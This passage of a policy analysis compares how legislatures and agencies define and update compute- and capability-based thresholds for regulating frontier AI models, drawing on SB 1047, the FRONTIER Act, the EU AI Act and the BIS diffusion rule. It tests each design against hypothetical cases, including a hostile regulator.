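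The direction of the correction may also matter. Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank threshold, and the Assembly narrowed SB 1047 after industry complained. Companies wrongly covered by a threshold know it and can afford lobbyists, while the people at risk from a model it misses usually find out later. If this pattern holds, legislatures will raise outdated thresholds faster than they lower them, which should reassure open-weight developers more than safety advocates.

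### The four test cases

The efficient model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and has the dangerous skill of an older model that took ten times as many. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover it. At the rate in the worked example, better algorithms alone would produce such a model about four and a half years after the original, and distillation could do it much sooner. The "or" clause in SB 1047's May version would probably have covered it, but that clause compared general performance, so it could have excluded a model with one dangerous skill and mediocre scores elsewhere. The final version would not have covered the efficient model under either test. A company threshold would cover it only if a company that spends heavily published it.

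Every fixed compute threshold now in force or enacted covers the ordinary model of 2029, which takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. A $100 million cost floor would exempt it, since training it costs about $27 million at the assumed prices. For an open-weight developer, this exemption is the best argument for a cost floor, because it requires no judgement about danger and the developer can work out before training starts whether it applies. But the floor would also exempt a dangerous model that cost the same.

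A fixed number fails almost by definition with the unlisted danger, because the statute does not measure what makes the model dangerous. The model took 5 × 10^25 operations, and only the legislature can respond, which might take 80 days or eight years. Company-based coverage does better if the model comes from a covered company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such companies could regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency they find in their systems. Such a report could describe a skill at manipulating people, even if the legislature had not thought of it.

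A fixed number constrains the hostile regulator as well as any design can. The administration wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 to cover a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, but it has no power to do so. Its best remaining option is to dispute the count. If the developer trained on text another model generated, and generating it took 5 × 10^25 operations, a regulator could claim that the true total is 1.1 × 10^26. A statute can prevent this by defining which operations count, although the definition will become outdated along with the number. Under H.R. 9917 the administration would not need this argument, because the Secretary could rewrite the definition at the next yearly update.

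## Formulas that move the threshold automatically

A legislature can also write a fixed formula into the statute, so that the threshold changes with a measured quantity without anyone deciding to move it. The "similar performance" clause in SB 1047's May version was a partial example, since it would have covered smaller models as algorithms improved.

A formula can tie the threshold to prices, to the most advanced models in existence, or to the most advanced models that anyone can download, and the results differ greatly.

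### Following prices

The best-known American example is in merger law, which requires companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies before a merger above a certain value. In 2000 Congress set the basic figure at $50 million and told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year in line with gross national product, which tracks economic growth as well as prices. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The commission publishes the new figure but has no discretion over it.

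State AI laws could index their $500 million revenue floor in the same way, but indexing would make little difference. At 3 percent a year, the floor would reach about $580 million after five years, and a fast-growing startup would cross it only slightly later.

Indexing a cost floor to consumer prices can also make it worse. Consumer prices rise while computing gets cheaper, so an indexed $100 million floor on training cost would exempt even more models each year than a fixed one. A legislature could instead index the floor to the price of computing. The floor would then fall as computing got cheaper and always correspond to the same number of operations, so it would work as a fixed compute threshold.

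### Following the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold covers models that come close to the most advanced ones. For example, a statute might cover any model trained with at least one tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far.

Suppose the largest run in 2026 takes 10^27 operations, so the threshold starts at 10^26. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that the compute needed for a given level of skill halves every 16 months.

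| Year | Largest run | Threshold (one tenth) | Compute needed to match the best model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 2027 | 4.2 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^28 | 7.4 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The threshold rises 74-fold in three years. It would rise 47-fold at the low end of Epoch's interval and 118-fold at the high end, so nobody in 2026 could closely predict the 2029 threshold. After about 14 months, a new model as capable as the best model of 2026 would fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover such a model in 2029.

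The growth also lets more capable models fall outside the law. A model just below the threshold in 2029 would be roughly as capable as one that needed 3.5 × 10^28 operations in 2026, 35 times as many as that year's largest run used. If the best model of 2026 was dangerous enough to need a safety plan, this one presumably would be too.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the law covering a small group of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects total training compute, divides it among runs of different sizes using past patterns, and counts the models above each threshold. With fixed thresholds, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (both 90 percent intervals), with more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold instead covers every model within a factor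 of ten of the largest run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The fixed-threshold figures are running totals, while the relative ones count new models each year. Fifteen models a year for four years makes 60, which is within the range for the 10^26 threshold. The two designs may therefore cover similar numbers of models by 2028 and differ mostly after that. The relative threshold can also be stricter at first. When Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26, a threshold of one tenth of its compute would probably have been well below the American threshold.

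The steady count also depends on the leaders continuing to spend much more on training than everyone else. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued in early 2025 that larger initial training runs might be reaching their limits, while companies were improving models in other ways, such as having them reason for longer before answering. If the leaders stopped outspending everyone else, he expected many more companies to produce frontier models. A one-tenth threshold would then stop rising, and more developers would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Developers who had counted on a rising threshold would be covered without any change in the law.

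Maldonado points out that Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models instead of by compute. The 10^25 presumption stays fixed as those models improve, but a developer can then rebut it more easily for the same model. Caputo doubts that the capability test will have much effect in practice. The EU's AI Office has limited resources and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so he expects the numerical cutoff to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests.

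### The AI diffusion rule: following what is already public

A threshold can also follow the best model that anyone can download. The main example is the AI diffusion rule, an export control that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule restricted sales of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the initial threshold as 10^26 operations.

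BIS did not require a licence for open-weight models and described this as consistent with its general practice. National Law Review explains that the export regulations do not apply to published software and technology. The security conditions for foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), similarly exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

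The threshold for closed models also rose with the best published model. Stopping a foreign military from buying a closed model achieves little if it can download one at least as good. The formula applies the idea of marginal risk, and BIS presented the exemptions as a way to address "only the starkest risks identified at the frontier".

Law firms described the formula differently. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes an exemption for closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes one for closed models trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match that published model's performance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, even if they took more than 10^26 operations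 to train.

Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but better algorithms would now let a developer match it with 1.2 × 10^26. A company's closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 would need no licence under ArentFox Schiff's description, but would need one under Perkins Coie's. Under the Sandler description, someone would have to test both models. Some of the difference may come from summarising a long provision in one sentence, but an exporter would need to know which version was right.

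A closed model made by further training an open one also stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie describes the 25 percent as a share of total training operations, while National Law Review describes it as a share of the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model. Under the second description, publishing one very large open-weight model would raise the allowance for every company, including those that had started from a much smaller one.

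The formula was never used. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the planned action as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The administration objected to the rule's burden on companies and its treatment of friendly countries, so the withdrawal is not much evidence against the formula.

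*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. This seems right for any closed model that a published one can match, but less convincing for a closed model well ahead of everything published, which would still have needed a licence.

For a safety law, the bigger problem is that any developer in any country can raise the threshold by publishing a more capable model. Even if that release was a mistake, it exempts every later model of the same ability. The exemption may be reasonable if the skill is available to everyone, but a general benchmark score would not establish this. A published model could match a closed one on mathematics and coding but be much less helpful to someone making a pathogen.

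### Covering models until their risks are understood

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a different kind of moving category, defined partly by an "epistemic element" that would separate well-understood models from those that may pose unfamiliar risks. New models would start inside the category and leave it once regulators understood what they could do.

The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the EPA keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. As the list grows, the set of chemicals that need a licence changes without an amendment to the act.

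This approach suits models whose abilities nobody can fully predict. It would also give open-weight developers a way out of coverage regardless of their size. Outside researchers can study a model whose weights are published more closely than one available only through a company's website.

But the analogy with chemicals is weak in one important way, because benzene is the same whoever makes it, while every new model is different. A list of individual models would not cover the next one, so regulators would have to approve whole classes, such as all models below some level of skill. According to the survey, an epistemic definition would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator with power to sort models by a specified process. If a regulator sorts the models, the formula is no longer automatic.

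Understanding a risk also doesn't make it small. If tests proved that a model can help a novice make a weapon, the model would leave the category just as its danger was confirmed. A statute with an epistemic element therefore needs a separate rule for known dangers.

### A definition that gets regular updates

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, asks Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce body that tests AI models, to develop a "dynamic definition" of a frontier model. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and develop a process for updating it regularly as the technology changes.

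The proposal addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds because it would cover a model that has a dangerous skill but was trained with little compute. It would also spare harmless models what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reports. But she wants the category to cover relatively few models and also to capture the greatest risks, and these aims may conflict. If 200 models can one day help a novice make a biological weapon, a definition based on that skill has to cover all 200. Keeping the number small would mean raising the required skill each year, as a frontier-relative threshold does.

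It is also not really a formula, because somebody at CAISI would have to choose the capabilities, the tests and the passing scores, and do so again at each update. An open-weight developer who worries about discretion is likely to be wary of the word "dynamic".

### Problems with measuring

A formula removes discretion over where to set the threshold, but someone still has to measure the quantity it follows. Nobody has a complete record of the largest training runs. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. A government could require developers to report their compute, but it would then have to decide whether to include unreleased models. If it does, developers will be subject to a threshold that they cannot check for themselves.

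Under the diffusion rule, developers could do the comparison themselves. ArentFox Schiff reports that a company could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify it. Self-classification is quick, but a company that wants to export has a reason to find that its model is no better than a public one. A safety law would also need to give clear authority to the official who publishes the figure, because *Legal Considerations* predicts that courts will be less willing than before to infer that power from a statute.

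Gaming a frontier-relative compute threshold is expensive. Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 takes a training run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would cost about $750 million at the 2026 prices assumed earlier. No company would spend that just to avoid writing a transparency report, but a company that trains such a model for other reasons may also exempt its own smaller models from the law. Gaming a threshold tied to public models can be much cheaper, because a company with several closed models could publish an older one of similar ability to exempt the rest.

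Comparing models by capability also creates disputes that comparing them by compute does not. Developers and regulators would have to agree on which benchmarks count, how to weight them and how close two models' scores must be for the models to be equivalent. As with any capability threshold, a developer would not know whether it was covered until after training.

A compute formula is much better in this respect. The largest run to date can't get smaller, so a developer who starts training below the threshold will still be below it at the end, unless somebody revises the estimate of the largest run downwards. A developer can't calculate the 2029 threshold exactly, but nearly all the uncertainty is about how much it will rise. A statute that used only the largest run of the past year would lose this advantage, because the threshold could fall after a year of smaller runs.

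### The four test cases

The efficient model, which took 2 × 10^25 operations and has the dangerous skill of an older model, falls below the one-tenth threshold from the start. By 2029 it would need about 370 times as much compute to be covered. The EU's capability test has a similar problem, because the model only matches a former leader. Open-weight developers are reassured that any given level of compute or skill will eventually fall outside the law. The efficient model has such a level of skill, but it can still help a novice make a weapon as well as before, however much other models improve. If the threshold instead followed the best public model and measured the dangerous skill directly, it could cover the efficient model before release, provided no public model already had that skill. The diffusion rule itself would not have done this, because it exempted published models.

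The one-tenth threshold exempts the ordinary model of 2029, which uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations, about 2 percent of the threshold. Its developer can be confident of this before training. A threshold based on public capability would also exempt it, but the developer could prove this only after finishing the model.

A formula based on compute or general benchmarks is no better than a fixed number at covering the unlisted danger, because it changes the threshold's value but not what the threshold measures. An epistemic element, which covers models because regulators do not yet understand them, has a better chance. But the model with this danger took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and regulators might assume it belongs to a familiar class and leave it uncovered.

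The hostile regulator wants to cover a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations when the threshold is 10^26. Under the one-tenth formula, it would have to claim that the largest run took no more than 6 × 10^26 operations, when it actually took 10^27. It might try to exclude computation spent on generating training text or on failed runs, but it would have to exclude two fifths of the total, and the claim would conflict with the leading developer's records. The regulator would have more discretion under a capability formula, because it could choose the benchmarks. With an epistemic element, it would hardly need an argument, since it could keep the model in the category by declining to say that it understood the risks.

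## Letting an agency set the threshold

Even under a formula, somebody has to choose the benchmarks and publish the figures. Through delegated rulemaking, a legislature can instead openly give an agency the power to set or change the threshold by regulation. The agency's discretion depends on the wording of the grant. Some grants let the agency replace the measure itself, while others let it change only the number, or change it in only one direction. In a bounded delegation, the statute confines the agency to a range, a direction or a list of factors.

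### Grants from widest to narrowest

The Center for AI Policy's model bill for licensing frontier models contains one of the widest grants of discretion anyone has drafted. The head of a new AI safety office could change any technical threshold in the bill's definitions, including those for advanced chips, large computing clusters and companies that use a lot of computation. The clause's only stated aim is to keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve. It sets no lower limit on the thresholds and doesn't tell the office to weigh the burden on developers. When a critic complained that the bill's threshold of 10^26 would become outdated, a member of the center replied that the bill already let the executive update it. That is a good answer to the complaint, but the same clause would alarm an open-weight developer.

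The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this, though its list of factors does at least include the burden on small businesses.

President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Department of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" under which developers must report a model, and to update them regularly. If Congress put the same words in a statute, an agency could choose both what to measure and where to set the threshold. The department had proposed a rule but not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the temporary threshold of 10^26 operations was the only one that ever applied.

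Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds for high-impact models "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It may also add benchmarks and indicators. It can raise or lower the figure of 10^25, and the article sets no range. Of the article's two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes large training runs more common.

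The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, apply to systems trained with more computation than an amount set by presidential decree. The decree set that amount at 10^26 operations, and the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

SB 1047 let a state agency change its two compute figures but not its dollar floors. If the agency adopted no regulation by 2027, the statute's figures stayed in force until it did. California's legislature removed a power over the definition from SB 53 before passing it.

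The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, would grant the narrowest discretion, letting an official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

| Law or proposal | What the agency may change | Direction | Limit on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill | Any technical threshold in the definitions | Both | None |
| Executive order of 2023 | The technical conditions, including the measure | Both | None |
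| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | Both | Must reflect the state of the art |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The compute figure | Both | None |
| SB 1047, final version | The two compute figures | Both | Cost floors of $100 million and $10 million |
| FRONTIER Act | The compute, revenue and spending figures | Up only | Never below the figures in the statute |

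### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925. It defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

The bill's definition of a frontier developer is harder to read. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, with computing power that meets "the technical specifications set forth in subsection (l)". The definitions are numbered rather than lettered, so none of them is subsection (l). The letter is probably left over from an earlier draft and refers to the twelfth definition, which is the one for a frontier model. The bill's other cross-references fit the same pattern, with (o) for the fifteenth definition and (v) for the twenty-second. On that reading, the technical specifications are the figure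 of 10^26. Congress could easily correct the reference, and it would be wise to do so before an agency interprets the phrase as permission to write the specifications itself.

The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model past 10^26 operations must produce transparency reports and incident reports, whatever their revenue. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit. A very large developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, must also hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. Its author had complained that an earlier draft would have let a lab with plenty of capital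 and no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The new lowest tier would cover such a lab, including one that gives away open-weight models.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would hold the rulemaking power and could "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not, taking into account algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on covered developers.

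The instruction can call for a threshold that the Under Secretary has no power to set. If better algorithms make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the threshold that best covers dangerous models is below 10^26, but the Under Secretary cannot go below 10^26. Progress in algorithms can therefore only be a reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

The safeguards for developers would also be more useful if the Under Secretary could tighten the threshold as well as loosen it. A change takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule and applies only to obligations that arise after that. Because the Under Secretary can only loosen the threshold, the delay mainly makes newly exempt developers wait six months for relief.

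The bill doesn't settle whether an Under Secretary could withdraw a predecessor's increase to the threshold. Federal law treats the repeal of a rule as a kind of rulemaking, so the Under Secretary might argue that withdrawing an increase doesn't require any power to lower the threshold. If one official raised the figure to 2 × 10^26 and the next withdrew the change, a developer at 1.5 × 10^26 would be covered again. A developer below 10^26 would not be covered in either case.

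The Under Secretary has more freedom over what covered developers must do, including the minimum content of safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary would review every year. The Under Secretary must also write criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", and the bill gives releasing a model's weights as an example. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model. A company that sold access to a model for a year and then published the weights would probably owe a second report. This duty is light, and reviewing a model again before an irreversible step is sensible, but an agency could make the duty heavier by requiring more in the report.

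New York divides the powers in the same way, since its financial regulator can add reporting duties but cannot change the 10^26 figure. An agency in Illinois would also need express authority to change it.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Because the Under Secretary could only loosen the threshold, Congress alone could extend these duties to a model below 10^26. This gives open-weight developers about as much reassurance as a law involving an agency can, but a safety advocate could object that neither the agency nor the states could set a lower threshold.

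That combination may not survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline under which federal law would displace only state laws that are less protective. A state could then presumably cover smaller models, and the strictest state's threshold would matter to every open-weight developer. No bill text had appeared a week later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the upward-only power. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan's version may matter more than the text she introduced with Obernolte.

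### When the agency does nothing

A regulator that can change a threshold can usually also decline to change it. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" act when necessary, but the Commission decides what is necessary.

The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

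Three months later, the EU's legislators amended the AI Act themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the threshold at 10^25, as the consolidated text of 27 July shows. It also restated the terms of the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either body may revoke the power at any time or object to a particular change. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026.

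Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one worries more about overregulating harmless models or missing dangerous ones. An open-weight developer whose harmless model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train still has to use the narrow rebuttal procedure to avoid the threshold's requirements. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare that developer, but it would also exempt the dangerous efficient model.

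Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it considered and rejected a change or never reached a decision, which is harder to defend. The FRONTIER Act would deal with this fairly well by requiring the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether to increase them, and publish the decision with its basis. Unfortunately, the required decision covers only increases. A statute could just as easily require a published answer on whether the threshold now misses dangerous models, even if it left the remedy to Congress.

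### What American courts allow

In the United States, a court may strike down an agency's new threshold if Congress did not clearly give the agency the power to set it. Three doctrines matter here, all concerning federal agencies. State courts apply their own rules.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would probably ask which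 side had the better reading of the statute, and the department might lose.

An express grant of authority to define the term is much safer. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, give the example of the federal pesticide law, which defines a "pest" to include any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. Congress left the definition to the official, so a court has little to interpret.

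The difference would matter for a law like SB 1047's May version, which covered models as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If such a law didn't say who works out the equivalent amount of computation each year, an agency that published a figure would be relying on an implied power, and developers could challenge it. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies know this and may regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits, which could also leave a threshold unchanged.

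The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress may delegate to an agency. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted guidance as vague as an instruction to be fair and equitable. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, when it rejected sweeping New Deal laws. In June 2025 it applied the same lenient test to uphold a federal fund for telephone and internet service, though some lawyers had expected it to adopt a stricter one. A grant of power as open as the model bill's would therefore probably survive, although courts expect more guidance when the power is more important.

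Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that tells an agency to define and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model, a phrase taken from the executive order. For ten years the agency uses a compute threshold. Then a new kind of AI system reaches the highest level of skill with little training computation, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised a new and larger licensing scheme based on less objective criteria, in which case the agency's broad authority would fail in the situation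 it was meant for.

The EU treaties set a comparable limit. The Commission may amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and the legislators must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The duration requirement is why the Commission's power over the AI Act's thresholds has a five-year term.

### Naming the term, the factors and the range

Courts are most likely to uphold a grant of authority that specifies which words the agency may change, what it must consider and how far it may go. These details also let developers see the limits of the agency's power before they commit money.

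For example, a statute might let an agency replace the number of operations in the definition of a frontier model with any number from 10^25 to 10^27. The agency would have to consider what recent models just below the threshold can do, how much a covered training run costs, how many developers a change would add, and what already published models can do. A new number would apply only to training runs that begin after the rule is final.

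If the statute names the term an agency may change, the agency cannot claim that power over the number includes power over the definition of a developer, and a developer cannot claim that Congress never meant the number to change. The legislature also has to decide whether the agency may change the measure, because an agency with express power over a compute figure might still lack the power to use anything other than compute. If the legislature wants the agency to respond to a danger that compute does not track, it has to say so, preferably with an example.

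A list of factors limits an agency only if the agency has to explain how it weighed them. A list that ends with a catch-all for anything else the agency finds relevant, as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act does, limits it very little. The choice of factors also influences whether the agency tightens or loosens the threshold. The model bill lists only security risks, so it gives an official reasons to tighten the threshold and none to loosen it. In the example above, the last factor concerns marginal risk, which can be a reason not to lower the threshold.

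The range is the part of the law that an open-weight developer can rely on without trusting the agency. If the range is 10^25 to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 will stay outside the law unless the legislature votes again. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 has no such assurance, because the agency could set the threshold above or below that figure.

A legislature can also delegate part of the definition to a standards body. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal agency may adopt a technical standard by reference but must name a particular version, while Congress may incorporate future versions directly. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of medicines that a private body revises. An AI law could likewise use a published standard for counting training operations, which would settle the disputes over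 synthetic data and restarted runs. The standards body would then hold the discretion, and people with time to attend its meetings would have considerable influence over the count.

### The case for delegation and the case against it

Expertise is the stronger part of the argument for delegation. A legislature handles everything from farm policy to defence, while an agency can hire people who test models every day. Most people would rather have those testers choose between two benchmarks for biological skill. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for staying flexible as capabilities and best practices change, without writing detailed technical standards into law. He is referring to the licensed organisations that would judge the largest developers' safety frameworks. Judging a framework takes technical skill and case-by-case attention, so it suits delegation. Setting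 a coverage threshold suits it less well, because deciding how many developers to regulate is a political choice that experts have no special claim to make.

Speed also matters, and the record is mixed. An agency can amend a rule without finding a majority in two chambers, but ordinary federal rulemaking can take from six months to over four years. The two best comparisons so far favour the legislature. New York's legislature replaced its whole definition in 80 days, though it had agreed on the text in advance. The European Commission has had the power to amend its threshold since August 2024 but has not used it.

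The most common objection is that the agency may overreach. The public blames a safety regulator for a disaster it missed but hardly notices the models that developers decided not to publish, so officials have a reason to lower the threshold whenever they are in doubt. Supporters of delegation can answer that courts review agency rules and that a statutory range limits how far the agency can lower the threshold. The range is the stronger answer because a lawsuit can take years, and a small open-weight group may be unable to afford one or wait for the result.

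Critics also worry about capture, which happens when the companies an agency regulates come to steer it. AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does. Van Arsdale and Frazier see this risk in the Federal Select Agents Program, which keeps the American list of dangerous pathogens and inspects the laboratories that hold them, often without an independent examiner. The largest developers might want a low threshold that burdens smaller open-weight competitors, or a high one that spares some of their own models. An agency that can only raise the threshold cannot lower it for them, but it could still raise it to spare their models. If the threshold rises too far, lowering it again would take either a disputed repeal or an act of Congress.

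The last objection is that the power could be used politically. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although the department's other under secretaries are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The post treats this mostly as a quirk of naming, since the June draft gave the same duties to a director whom the Secretary also appointed. Even so, an administration could give the job to a loyal official without a public hearing. Requiring confirmation would help somewhat, but an administration can find loyal people whom the Senate would confirm. It is safer to limit the power on the assumption that a hostile official will one day hold the job.

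Legislatures can also be hostile or captured, which opponents of delegation sometimes overlook. A majority that dislikes a developer can lower a threshold by statute without giving reasons, while an agency has to publish its reasons. But a legislature has to assemble that majority in public each time, and an official with broad delegated authority can change the threshold without one.

### The four test cases

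The unbounded grant here is like the model bill's, but it expressly lets the agency change the measure as well as the number. The bounded grant is the example above, which lets the agency change only the number, and only between 10^25 and 10^27. The threshold starts at 10^26 in both.

Training the efficient model took 2 × 10^25 operations. With an unbounded grant, the agency could add a test for the dangerous skill and cover this model without covering harmless ones of the same size. The agency should also have some warning, because the older model, trained with ten times the compute, had the same skill. With a bounded grant, the agency would have to lower the number below 2 × 10^25, which would cover nearly as many models as the EU's threshold does. The unbounded grant is better here, provided the agency acts before the developer publishes the weights.

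The ordinary model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and is harmless. Under either grant of authority, the agency could exempt it by raising the threshold, but its developer could not count on that when training started. The European experience suggests that the agency might well leave the threshold unchanged. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer the same chance of relief and no more certainty.

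The unlisted danger is the best argument for an unbounded grant. The agency could write a new test for manipulation, or for heavy computation at the time of use, and the rule would probably survive in court if Congress had clearly authorised a change of measure. With a bounded grant, the agency could cover the model by lowering the threshold below 5 × 10^25, but this would also cover many models that don't share the danger. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold or designate a single model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models, judged by criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Designating one model wouldn't affect other developers, although a model that is ordinary in everything except manipulation might not meet the criteria.

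The hostile regulator wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 to cover a model that took 6 × 10^25. An unbounded grant lets it do this, or write a capability test tailored to the disliked developer's model. A bounded grant stops it only if the lower limit is high enough, and the same limit binds the honest regulator who wants to cover the efficient model.

| Lowest number the agency may set | Can an honest regulator cover the efficient model (2 × 10^25)? | Can a hostile regulator cover its target (6 × 10^25)? |
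|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 10^26 (FRONTIER Act) | No | No |

A lower limit on the threshold cannot stop the hostile regulator without also stopping the honest one, because the honest one has to lower the threshold further. The compromise in the middle row is the worst of the three. Limiting how fast the agency can lower the threshold has the same defect. If the agency could only halve it once a year, the hostile regulator would reach its target with the first change, to 5 × 10^25, while the honest one would need three changes to get below 2 × 10^25.

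The lower limit of 10^26 operations protects the disliked developer only while its models stay below it. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act covers it, and a hostile Under Secretary could use the power over safety frameworks and reports to make publishing weights as burdensome as the statute allows.

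## Notice and comment before a change takes effect

Even an agency with broad power over a threshold usually cannot change it immediately. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to use notice and comment for most rules. The agency publishes its proposal, accepts public comments, and answers the important ones before the rule becomes final.

### From proposal to lawsuit

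The process starts with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. An open-weight developer can therefore learn roughly where the threshold may go. This warning is fairly reliable. Between 1976 and 1990, the Department of the Interior finalized nearly 88 percent of the rules it proposed.

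The public then often has 30 to 60 days to respond. A developer can submit test results, cost estimates or a different threshold, all of which go into the record. A court reviewing the rule will look mainly at that record, so a developer who doesn't raise an objection during the comment period may find it hard to raise it in a lawsuit.

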